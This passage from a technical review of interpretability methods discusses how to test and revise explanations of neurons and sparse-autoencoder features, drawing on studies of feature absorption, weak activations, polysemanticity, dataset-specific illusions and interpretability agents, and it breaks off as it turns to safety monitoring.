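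Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Unlike real directions, the artificial ones were active independently of one another. Still, the result suggests that an explanation can describe an SAE feature perfectly even if the feature doesn't match anything the network represents separately.

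### A short checklist

1. Score the same items with rules that ignore the explanation, such as mark counts, fixed positions and text averages, and publish the best result beside the real one.
2. Swap in the explanation of another feature, first a random one and then a related one. Then try a version of the real explanation that is plainly too broad.
3. Cut passages at random offsets, and give silent texts the same pattern of marks as activating ones. Keep the special token that opens a text. When Chen left it out, recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.08 with the stored ones, compared with 0.98 when it was there.
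4. Report how much of a correlation comes from within texts.
5. Repeat the test on fresh draws with the explanation held fixed. van der Ben and colleagues advise caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the best features overlap less than twice as much as chance predicts. They also ask for the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws and the explainer's version.
6. Run the whole procedure on an artificial neuron with a known exception, and check that leaving out the exception lowers the score.
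7. Add a random network if the claim is about what training produced.

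## Working out what an exception shows

Even with a sound scoring procedure, exceptions that look alike can have different causes. If an explanation predicts firing and the neuron is silent, somebody may have mislabelled the text, the explanation's wording may be too vague, or the neuron may really not respond to that input. The table lists six checks in rough order of effort. They work best on a batch of perhaps 50 exceptions, since a single one rarely reveals a pattern. The tester can drop the exceptions that one check accounts for before starting the next.

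| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the data, labels or simulator | Recompute the activation in the full passage and have a person label it | The exception disappears |
| Loose wording | Generate texts from the phrase, and others from the activating examples alone | The neuron fires on the second set but not the first |
| Weak activation | Sort the neuron's firings by strength | The misses are mostly faint firings |
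| Second meaning | Describe the misses on their own | The new phrase predicts further misses |
| Explanation tied to one dataset | Score it on another collection of text | The error rate rises sharply |
| Gap in the neuron's behaviour | Generate texts that people can't tell from activating ones, and look for another unit that fires instead | The neuron stays silent on them |

### Errors in the data and the labels

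In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied a feature that fires on DNA sequences. Their labeller was a program that checked whether a string looked like a random series of the letters A, T, C and G. Its yes-or-no labels correlated at 0.8 with the feature's activations. The researchers then read a sample of the disagreements, and in all but two the feature was firing on DNA that the program had missed. For example, the program rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature also fired on the punctuation that introduces the sequence in "5'-TCT". Ablating the feature there made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed, so this firing was useful too.

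A poor labeller can make a good explanation look bad. Another feature in the same study fires on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Its correlation with the program's labels was only 0.38. The researchers attributed this mostly to the program, which also counted hexadecimal strings as base64, even though the SAE has a separate feature for them.

Shortening a passage can also create exceptions. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* cut texts down to ten tokens on either side of the token that activated a feature, and many features no longer fired on their own examples. The researchers kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened texts. Without this filter, a tester would count the lost firings as false alarms. A tester can check for this by running the full passage through the network again, including the special opening token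 that Chen found to be essential.

If the activation is right, the simulator may have made a wrong prediction. A person who reads the phrase and the text can judge whether firing was the natural prediction. If only the simulator was wrong, the exception doesn't count against the explanation.

### Loose wording

Cunningham and colleagues found an SAE feature that fires on apostrophes in general, and others that fire on them only in certain words. One fires on the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll", and another on the apostrophe in "don't" and "won't". The explanation "apostrophes" fits the general feature. For the "don't" feature, it wrongly predicts firing at every "I'll", but adding a few words to the explanation would remove all of these false alarms.

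It can be hard to tell a vague phrase from a neuron that fails to fire on some of its inputs, since both produce false alarms. One way to tell them apart is to have a language model write one set of texts from the phrase and another from the activating examples alone. If the neuron fires only on the texts written from the examples, the phrase has left out something the examples contain. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* reports that, in preliminary experiments, adding an automatic description to the examples in the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers believe this happened because some descriptions were too general. The description "belt" would probably have the same effect for a feature that fires on "under someone's belt".

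### Weak activations

Misses often occur where a neuron fires only weakly. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that fires on Arabic script, which they chose because a program can recognise the script from its characters. They estimated how much more likely each token was to appear in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole, and compared this with the feature's activation. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share rose to 98% for activations above 5 and fell to 25% where the feature was barely active.

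So about three-quarters of the faintest firings are exceptions to "Arabic script". But the faintest firings aren't random, because they land on Arabic script about 190 times as often as the 0.13% expected from a feature that fired at random.

Anthropic's next study tested features whose meaning a program can't check. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of the time. They picked four features with straightforward explanations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activating texts for each feature on this scale:

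- 0: the explanation is irrelevant to the whole text.
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the activating words.
- 2: it is loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text near them.
- 3: it cleanly identifies the activating words.

Texts that strongly activated a feature all fitted its explanation well, but the fit got worse as activation fell. The bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The transit feature fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts.

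Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons why a feature's weak activations might fit its explanation less well. The strength of an activation might reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is. The SAE might have separated features imperfectly, or features whose directions aren't quite at right angles might interfere with each other. The explanation might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. If so, the weak activations are the best available evidence for correcting it.

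#### Can a tester ignore them?

The researchers were "not too concerned" about the poor fit of very weak activations. They had seen that rounding small activations down to zero can improve the fit at the low end without making the SAE much worse at rebuilding the layer. They also argue that the largest activations affect the model most. Bricken and colleagues had a strong case for this in 2023 because their model had one layer and its output scores depended almost linearly on each feature. The researchers acknowledge that for deeper models the claim rests on conjecture and rough arguments.

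*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, points out that most firings are weak. By the rubric's ratings, the median text that activates the bridge feature is irrelevant to the bridge. The critic estimates from the published graph that the label fits fewer than 10% of the feature's activations. An alarm that shut a system down whenever the "code error" feature fired would therefore keep shutting it down over harmless text, and a higher threshold would let some real errors through.

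The main experimental evidence against ignoring weak firings comes from vision. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng set each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero, one channel at a time. A channel is a set of units that look for the same pattern in different parts of an image, and the researchers treated its average activation as one neuron. For each image x they calculated the channel's impact, I(x). This is the average of how much the channel improves the network's accuracy and how much it reduces its loss, each as a fraction of the network's total. They then ranked the images by activation and computed the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction β:

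TI(β) = Σ_top β |I(x)| / Σ_all |I(x)|.

If every image mattered equally, TI(β) would equal β.

| Images with the highest activation | Share of impact, all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

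Oikarinen and Weng describe the impact as spread "quite evenly" across inputs. That is true of the first layer but an overstatement for the last group, where the top tenth of images accounts for about 40% of the impact. Their practical conclusion is still sound, because one earlier method explains a neuron from its top 15 images, which account for about a quarter of 1% of its impact.

Parts of the design probably make the impact look more even than it is. Setting a channel to zero disturbs every image on which its average is above zero, including ordinary ones. Replacing it with its mean would have left the ordinary images nearly unchanged. The sum also uses absolute values, so small helpful and harmful effects add up instead of cancelling. The result may not carry over to SAE features, because setting a feature to zero changes nothing on the many inputs where it is already zero.

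#### What would settle it

Anthropic's argument concerns the effect of one firing, while Oikarinen and Weng's result concerns the total over all inputs. Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times, 100 times at strength 10 and the other 9,900 times at strength 0.5. If effects are proportional to activation, each strong firing has 20 times the effect of a weak one. But the strong firings add up to 1,000 and the weak ones to 4,950, so the strong ones supply only 17% of the total.

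The choice of output measure can reverse this. For example, the divergence used in ablation scoring depends roughly on the square of a small change. When the strengths are squared, the strong firings add up to 10,000 and the weak ones to 2,475, so the strong firings account for 80% of the total. A claim about whether weak firings matter is therefore incomplete without the output measure used.

To find out whether a particular neuron's weak firings matter, a tester can ablate the weak and strong firings separately. The tester first sets the activation to its resting value only where the firing is weak, and adds up the change in the output over a representative sample of text, then does the same for the strong firings. If the weak firings contribute a few percent of the effect, the tester can leave them out of the explanation and publish the threshold with it. If they contribute a third, an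 explanation of the neuron's role in the model has to cover them. Anthropic's rounding result can't replace this test, because it concerns how well the SAE rebuilds the layer, not how one feature's weak firings affect the output.

An alarm can be judged without the ablation, by its precision and recall at the threshold it will use. A commenter on the critique raises a harder case, in which the model detects a concept such as deception from several weakly active features together. Ablating the weak firings of just one feature would not reveal this, so the test would have to ablate those of the whole group.

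### A second meaning

Weak activations can also have their own clear pattern. Oikarinen and Weng show two channels from the last group of layers in ResNet-50. Channel 140 responds to birds throughout its range, with different kinds of bird at different strengths. Channel 136 responds to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals at lower activations. The explanation "snow sports" would fit all of channel 136's top images but not the dogs. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues report that the single dimension that best represents apostrophes in a language model also represents other things at other activation levels.

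A tester can set aside the original explanation and describe only the misses. If that description correctly predicts firings on fresh inputs, the neuron has a second meaning. If the misses have nothing in common, they are more likely to be noise or interference. For channel 136, a tester would write "dogs" and then try new pictures of dogs, including some without snow. The pictures without snow are needed because a single broader idea, such as dog sledding, might otherwise account for both groups.

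A neuron can have several meanings besides its main one, and these can appear when it fires strongly as well as weakly. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They warn that many polysemantic neurons appear to have one meaning if a researcher looks only at the top examples. In their evaluation, a blinded annotator therefore rated examples from eleven evenly spaced levels of activation. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator couldn't suggest what it might represent. The median activation interval for SAE features scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

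### An explanation that holds on one dataset

Sometimes an explanation's misses appear only when a tester tries text from a different source. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Their main example is neuron 221 of BERT. The sentences that activated it most had one theme on Quora, another in Wikipedia and a third in novels.

Their controls show how easily the illusion arises. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether these were top sentences from one dataset or random ones. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons, but in only 14% of random sets. However, they also found one in the top sentences for 82% of random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of neurons. Coherent top sentences are therefore weak evidence that a particular neuron represents anything.

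The researchers trace the illusion to three sources. First, each dataset covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction differ from one dataset to the next. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences at the far end of a direction are therefore often close neighbours that resemble each other whether or not the direction has a meaning. Third, the annotators varied widely in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

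BERT has some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within one dataset, this happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-token pairs. It happened in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, and for about 1.6% the token's frequency also changed the same way in all four.

Scoring the explanation on a second collection exposes the problem, but the tester should compare activation levels as well as rankings. For most pairs of datasets, the top ten activations in one were all higher than the top ten in the other. A sentence that ranks near the top in novels might activate the neuron only moderately compared with sentences from Quora, so an apparent change of meaning may be a difference between strong and weak activations. If both kinds of text activate the neuron equally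 strongly in a mixed collection, the neuron has two meanings and the first dataset revealed only one.

Later researchers have tried to guard against the illusion from the start. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and the top texts for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. This is a useful minimum, but a neuron could still have a further meaning in a third kind of text. The researchers also acknowledge that a neuron might reach its maximum activation in only one kind of context.

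### A neuron that skips some of its inputs

If false alarms remain after the labels, wording and dataset have all been ruled out as causes, the neuron itself may sometimes fail to fire where it should. These failures can be rare enough to read one by one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied a feature that fires on a word if "board" followed that word earlier in the text. In a million tokens, the researchers found 68 places where the feature should have fired and didn't, and they checked every one by hand.

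#### Feature absorption

Some SAE features have gaps because another feature detects part of what they would otherwise detect. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature of Gemma 2 2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A narrower feature, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

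The researchers showed that the narrower feature had taken over the information about the first letter. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the layer's activations, to recognise words that start with S. It recognised "short", so the activations contained this information. They then had the model complete sentences of the form "short has the first letter:" and measured the correct letter's score minus the average score of the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature lowered this measure far more than ablating any other feature. Finally, they removed the part of that feature's direction that lies along the probe's "starts with S" direction. Ablating what was left had no significant effect.

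The "short" feature has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But on this word it is about five times as active as the main feature typically is, so it contributes a similar amount.

This happens because an SAE is trained to use few features at once. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE could represent it with two active features, one for the letter and one for the word. Suppose the two features' directions have length 1 and are at right angles, and the penalty is the sum of the activations. If each feature has an activation of 1, the penalty is 2. A single feature of length 1 that points along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the layer equally well, with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favors keeping the letter feature off for "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial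 features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE's version of the broader feature stayed off whenever the narrower one fired.

To measure how common this is, the researchers take the words that the probe classifies correctly but that activate none of the main features for the letter. They count a case as absorption if one other feature has by far the largest ablation effect and points at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They consider the measure conservative because it leaves out cases where several features contribute to the absorption or the main feature still activates weakly.

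Feature splitting looks similar but is easier to describe. In another SAE for the same model, one feature fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". The explanation "starts with L" would give false alarms for either feature, but a reader can predict these errors because they follow a rule. A reader would not guess, however, that a feature for words starting with S skips "short". The Arabic-script feature has both predictable and unpredictable gaps. When the tokenizer splits a character into several tokens, the feature fires only on the last. In the sampled texts, it was also silent on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

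Absorption comes from training an SAE, so it can't explain the gaps of an ordinary neuron.

#### Sensitivity

Testing for gaps usually requires a phrase describing the feature, and that phrase may be wrong. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids this by giving GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, but no explanation of it. The model writes ten similar texts, and the feature's sensitivity is the share of these that activate it.

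The researchers applied this to 2,061 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Most were fairly sensitive. But of the 1,347 with an explanation score of at least 0.9, which is high enough to pass by the standard measure, 82 fired on half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

Bad generated texts could have produced the same result, so people compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated". This is good evidence that the gaps come from the features rather than from bad texts. It is less certain how common the gaps are, because the researchers removed 79% of the sample by excluding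 rare features and those that didn't fire on shortened texts.

The cut-off that some SAEs use to select features can also cause gaps. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only the k features with the highest scores and set the others to zero. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the features active on the original were still active. For features active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, sensitivity averaged 0.645 when k was 32 and 0.497 when k was 128. Keeping more features makes them less reliable because scores are closer together further down the ranking, so a small change in wording can reorder them. Among the active features closest to the cut-off, 94.1% dropped out under paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

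In these SAEs, the total number of features made little difference. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that wider SAEs have lower average sensitivity, but most of its SAEs were far larger and many used a different selection rule, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Huang, Jiang and colleagues also caution that some features may represent the wording itself, and these should stop activating when the wording changes.

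A tester can distinguish these gaps by looking at the feature's score before the cut-off. If the score is just below the cut-off, the feature responded but another feature displaced it. If the score is far below and another feature carries the same information, absorption is likely. If the score is far below and no other feature carries that information, the explanation probably leaves out a condition, and the tester should re-examine its wording.

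### A bad explanation or no pattern at all?

When an explanation fails every check and rewriting it doesn't help, the neuron may still have a pattern that nobody has managed to put into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test for such a pattern by asking a judge to find the intruder among five short texts. Four of the texts activate the feature at a similar strength, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. The activating tokens are highlighted in the four texts, and random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. A judge who guesses is right 20% of the time.

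The researchers took the test themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a very small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores put the features in much the same order (a correlation of 0.85) but were generally somewhat lower, though newer models might close that gap.

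If judges find the intruder easily but the explanation scores badly, the explanation is at fault, because the four activating texts evidently share something that people can see but the explanation doesn't express. If judges do no better than guessing and dozens of candidate explanations have also failed, the neuron probably has no pattern that a person could use.

A low intruder score has other possible causes, however. A polysemantic neuron might supply four texts with three different meanings, so the intruder doesn't stand out. Sorting the activating texts into groups and repeating the test within each group would reveal this. The judge would also miss a pattern that depends on a whole page, because the texts are only 32 tokens long. Luck also affects the score, especially when there are few trials. A judge who guesses gets at least three out of ten right about a third of the time, but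 scores 30% or more on 50 trials only about 6% of the time.

A high score could also be misleading. The highlighted words in the intruder are random, so a judge might pick it out because they look arbitrary, without understanding what the other four texts share. Highlighting the kind of word that the feature usually fires on there would make the test stricter.

Running the test at each level of activation also helps interpret weak firings. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy was up to 20% lower for the weakest tenth of activations than for the strongest, but still well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% even in that tenth, so their weak firings have a recognisable pattern.

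In a variant, all five texts activate the feature, but one, the intruder, does so at a different strength. If a feature simply detected one concept, the intruder would be impossible to find. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when four texts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest. With the strengths reversed, it succeeded only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing, perhaps because the strong example is the most typical of the five and so looks least like an intruder. The results rule out the idea that most of these features are simple on-off detectors of a single concept. They don't show whether the weak texts are weaker examples of the same concept or examples of a different one, so a tester still has to describe the weak texts separately and test that description on new text.

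## Revising, splitting or accepting an explanation that has exceptions

Once a tester knows what causes the exceptions, they can revise the explanation, split it into several descriptions, or accept it as it is. Revising works when the exceptions follow a rule, as when the "stop" neuron doesn't activate unless "don't" or "won't" comes first. Splitting works when the exceptions form a group of their own, like the dogs that activate a channel described as "snow sports". The remaining exceptions usually have nothing in common, and whether they are acceptable depends on what the explanation is for.

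### Revising with counterexamples

In 2023, OpenAI reported that explanations scored higher after revision. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, the researchers ran the neuron on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the activations. For the explanation "the word stop", GPT-4 might propose "the bus stop", "stop talking" and "don't stop now". The "stop" neuron fires only on the last of these, so the next version might be "stop in a negative command". Another round would show that this version wrongly predicts firing on "never stop trying" and misses "it won't stop raining", and a further revision would bring it close to the right condition.

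Counterexamples written to fit the current phrase can't show where the neuron fires on text the phrase doesn't cover. If the tester relies on them alone, revisions can only make the phrase narrower, and the process would end at "stop after don't". To prevent this, the tester has to add a fresh sample of the neuron's real firings in every round.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for false alarms among non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones. They also write each explanation as a set of separate components and refine it through a tree of revisions, and they report better explanations from both changes. Separate components should help with exceptions in particular, because a counterexample can count against one component without counting against the others.

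Some explanations need to be tested with examples designed to disprove them. A feature described as "reasoning" might respond only to words that often accompany reasoning. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by inserting tokens into text and by building counterexamples with a language model's help. If the word "therefore" in a cake recipe were enough to activate such a feature, the explanation should name the word instead of reasoning.

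In *NeuronScope*, revision raised the correlation score by about 0.05 for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and about 0.10 for neurons in Qwen3-4B, compared with the same system without revision. Most of the gain came within five rounds. In each round, a model writes eight revised descriptions and the system keeps the best. This revision loop uses less information than OpenAI's, because the model receives the earlier descriptions and their scores but not the inputs on which they failed. For example, it may be given a phrase and its score of 0.45, but not the inputs about bus stops that the phrase got wrong.

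Five rounds of eight candidates produce 40 explanations, and the best-scoring one will look good partly by luck. If all 40 were equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score would be about 0.065 above the average. *NeuronScope* describes a held-out set for scoring the candidates but no separate set for the final comparison, so an unknown part of its gain could be due to this luck.

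### Agents that design their own experiments

A language model with the right tools can run the whole loop of testing and revising an explanation itself. MAIA, a 2024 agent for studying vision networks, was built on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. According to Atkinson and Feucht, it could retrieve the images that most activate a neuron, generate new ones, edit existing ones, ask for a description of an image, and log its experiments. Editing is the most useful of these for investigating exceptions. If a neuron responds to dogs in snow, the agent can remove the snow and leave the dog, which is a much cleaner test than finding a different picture of a dog.

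For artificial neurons with known descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's explanations to those of an earlier one-step method, and slightly preferred them to explanations by people with the same tools. But in the later crowdsourced study of real neurons, MAIA did no better than simpler methods.

Agents also have to decide when to stop. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.1 to study the components of circuits, reviews its last results, writes three to five hypotheses and proposes new experiments. It stops when it states a final hypothesis and requests no more experiments. SAIA, the vision agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), also tests its conclusion on new images. For example, if it concludes that a classifier recognises suits more readily in corporate settings,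 it tests images with and without that setting. If the conclusion fails, the agent starts a new round of hypotheses.

The extra stage is an improvement, but an agent that can retry until it passes will sometimes pass by luck. If a wrong explanation has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The final test should therefore use inputs that no earlier round has used.

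*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that keeps several competing hypotheses about a language model feature. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, computes seven measures, and revises the hypothesis to address the measures on which it does worst. One feature's original explanation was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent found that the feature responded to informal French instead. All four of its revisions mention French, and all four ranked above the original.

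The main result is less convincing than that example, because Marin-Llobet and Ferrando generated one baseline explanation and up to four revisions for each feature, then counted how often any of the revisions ranked first.

| Model that wrote and revised | Features | A revision ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83.3% |

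If a feature's baseline explanation and its four revisions were all equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80% of the time, or 67% with only two revisions. These win rates are therefore about what we would expect if revision achieved nothing, and for GPT-4o mini they may be worse. But they don't prove that revision is useless, since the number of revisions varied. A fair test would be to choose one revision using some of the prompts, then compare it with the baseline on other prompts. If the two were equally good, the revision would win 50% of the time.

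The tests are also small, so an explanation that gets all 12 of its positive prompts right could still be wrong on up to 22% of such prompts, at 95% confidence.

### Writing the exceptions as logic

A revised explanation often has the form "A or B, but not C". In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) wrote such explanations as logical formulas. They used images in which people had labelled every region with concepts such as "water", and searched for the combination of ANDs, ORs and NOTs that best matched the regions where a neuron fired. For one neuron in an image classifier, they found "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The formula includes the exception, so a reader who knows what counts as blue can tell which regions it excludes.

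As the maximum formula length increased from one concept to ten, the average IoU of the two sets of regions rose from about 0.06 to about 0.10. The average couldn't have fallen on the data used for the search, because the search could always keep the shorter formula.

IoU and F1 also make it very easy for a poor explanation to gain from an extra clause. Suppose an explanation matches Q inputs and the neuron fires on T inputs, with H in both groups, so that F1 = 2H / (Q + T). A new OR clause brings in ΔQ further inputs, and the neuron fires on ΔH of them. F1 then rises whenever

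ΔH / ΔQ > F1 / 2.

Adding a clause to an explanation with an F1 of 0.8 raises the score only if the neuron fires on more than 40% of the inputs that the clause adds. If the explanation's IoU is 0.06, its F1 is 0.11, and a clause can raise the score even if the neuron fires on only 6% of the added inputs. A long formula for a badly explained neuron may therefore consist mostly of clauses that are nearly always wrong. The remedy is to report the precision of each clause on the inputs that it alone adds.

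### Several descriptions for one neuron

If a neuron has unrelated meanings, separate descriptions are better than one sentence that joins them all with "or", because each can be tested and rejected separately. Kopf and colleagues (2025) do this in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. They take texts from the top of a unit's activation range, group them by similarity, and have a language model describe each group. Sorting can produce several groups even when the neuron has one meaning, so they also measure how similar the descriptions are. Near-identical descriptions suggest a single meaning. They report that PRISM's descriptions were more accurate than those of earlier methods, which wrote one description per unit.

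*NeuronScope* splits the text of the explanation instead of the examples. One model writes a long description that includes every plausible cue, another breaks it into single conditions ("This neuron activates when ..."), and a clustering program groups the conditions by similarity. Each group yields one description to revise. The system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. These averages cover only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer studied, which may well have more meanings than most.

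The published examples also raise doubts about whether the count is a count of meanings. One Llama neuron received three descriptions:

- the token "Rolla", the name of a town in Missouri
- towns and cities known for particular institutions or events
- any town or city in the world

These are three guesses at how broad one meaning is. If the neuron fires on every town, the first two are redundant. If it fires only on university towns, as the earlier Transluce explanation of the same neuron suggests (it lists Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and others), the last description adds thousands of false alarms. Together, the three cover exactly what the broadest one covers, so splitting the explanation hides the question a tester most needs to answer, which is how broad the meaning is.

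Another neuron had three draft explanations, which became 16 conditions and then six final descriptions. Three of the six concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in code. None mentions words like "calculate" and "compute", although the first draft began with them. Either the draft was wrong about those words or the final set has a gap, and high scores for all six descriptions wouldn't show which is true.

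The tester can find both problems by scoring the set as a whole and then removing one description at a time. A description is redundant if removing it creates no new misses, and too broad if it adds many inputs on which the neuron does not fire. Firings that match none of the descriptions are misses for the whole set, however well each description does individually.

### Why not list every exception?

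A tester could keep adding clauses to an explanation until no exceptions remain. With enough clauses, an explanation can fit any neuron, even one that fires at random, because the tester can list every passage on which the neuron fired. But such a list does not predict whether the neuron will fire on a new passage.

A language model can suggest hundreds of conditions in seconds, so less obvious versions of the same mistake are easy to make. Suppose a neuron fires on five of ten matching sentences for no discernible reason. The model suggests 1,000 independent conditions, such as "in the past tense" or "near a number", each true of about half of all sentences. The chance that a given condition is true of the five sentences on which the neuron fires and false of the other five is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 conditions does this, and so looks like a discovery,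 is about 62%. With 20 sentences instead of ten, that chance falls to about one in 1,000.

Testing on new inputs is the best protection against a condition that fitted the first ten sentences by luck. Such a condition will be right about half the time on the next ten. The tester should count how many exceptions the condition removes on the new inputs and how many correct predictions it makes wrong.

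When new inputs are scarce, it helps to penalize explanations for length. The minimum description length method from statistics adds the bits needed to write an explanation to the bits needed to list its remaining exceptions, and chooses the explanation with the lowest total. In the million-token text, for example, the "stop" neuron fires on 150 of 1,000 uses of "stop". Under the explanation "the word stop", listing the 850 uses on which the neuron is silent takes log₂ C(1000, 850), or about 605 bits. Each word from a 50,000-word vocabulary takes about 16 bits, so adding "after don't or won't" takes about 62 bits. The addition makes the list unnecessary, so the longer explanation has the lower total.

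Suppose that the neuron turns out to be silent on one of the 150 tokens that the longer explanation covers. Identifying that token takes log₂ 150, or about 7 bits, which is less than half of what a single extra word needs, so the token belongs in a list of known exceptions rather than in the explanation. Another four-word condition would save as many bits as it adds only if it removed about 14 exceptions. The exact figures depend on the vocabulary and on how one writes the list, but a clause still has to cover many exceptions to be worth adding.

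### What people overlook once they have an explanation

The opposite mistake is to stop revising an explanation too early because it sounds right. Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) studied a form of this mistake in human learners in *The Hazards of Explanation*. Participants learned to sort examples into categories, of artefacts in one experiment and of people in the other. The researchers asked some participants to explain why examples belonged to their categories, while others studied without having to explain. Explaining often helps people learn, but when the most obvious pattern had exceptions, those who explained made more errors than the others because they kept applying the pattern where it didn't hold.

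The task in these experiments resembles explaining a neuron from 20 highlighted passages, although the experiments didn't involve neural networks. It's natural to look for an explanation that covers most of the passages and to treat the rest as noise. Zhang and colleagues observed, with pairs of SAE features, that language models writing explanations also over-generalise from the most striking tokens, though nobody has established that the cause is the same.

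One easy precaution is to separate writing an explanation from looking for its exceptions. Before anyone writes the explanation, a person or model notes what each passage contains, including the odd passages. Afterwards, a judge who didn't write the explanation marks the passages it fails to cover. Publishing a few of these beside the explanation also helps readers, who would otherwise see only the general pattern and are even less likely than the explanation's author to think of exceptions.

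### How accurate is accurate enough?

Somebody browsing for hypotheses can tolerate a lot of error. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has features for medical advice might search a collection of explanations and open the 20 best matches. If half of the explanations are wrong, the researcher loses about an hour to checking. Narrow explanations do more harm here than broad ones because they keep a neuron out of the search results. For example, if a neuron that responds to "stop" is labelled "referees in boxing", a researcher searching for "stop" won't find it.

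Exceptions matter more when an engineer edits a model, and the most important are misses, where a neuron fires on text that its explanation doesn't cover. Removing the GPT-2 XL neuron labelled "days of the week" also removes whatever it does when it fires on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on". Tests that use only sentences about weekdays won't detect this side effect. The engineer needs to measure the effect of the edit on ordinary text, and especially on text that activates the neuron without matching its explanation. Edits of this kind can work. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons in open models, chosen by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

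Safety monitoring is the most demanding use, because the events of interest are rare. Two calculations show how demanding.

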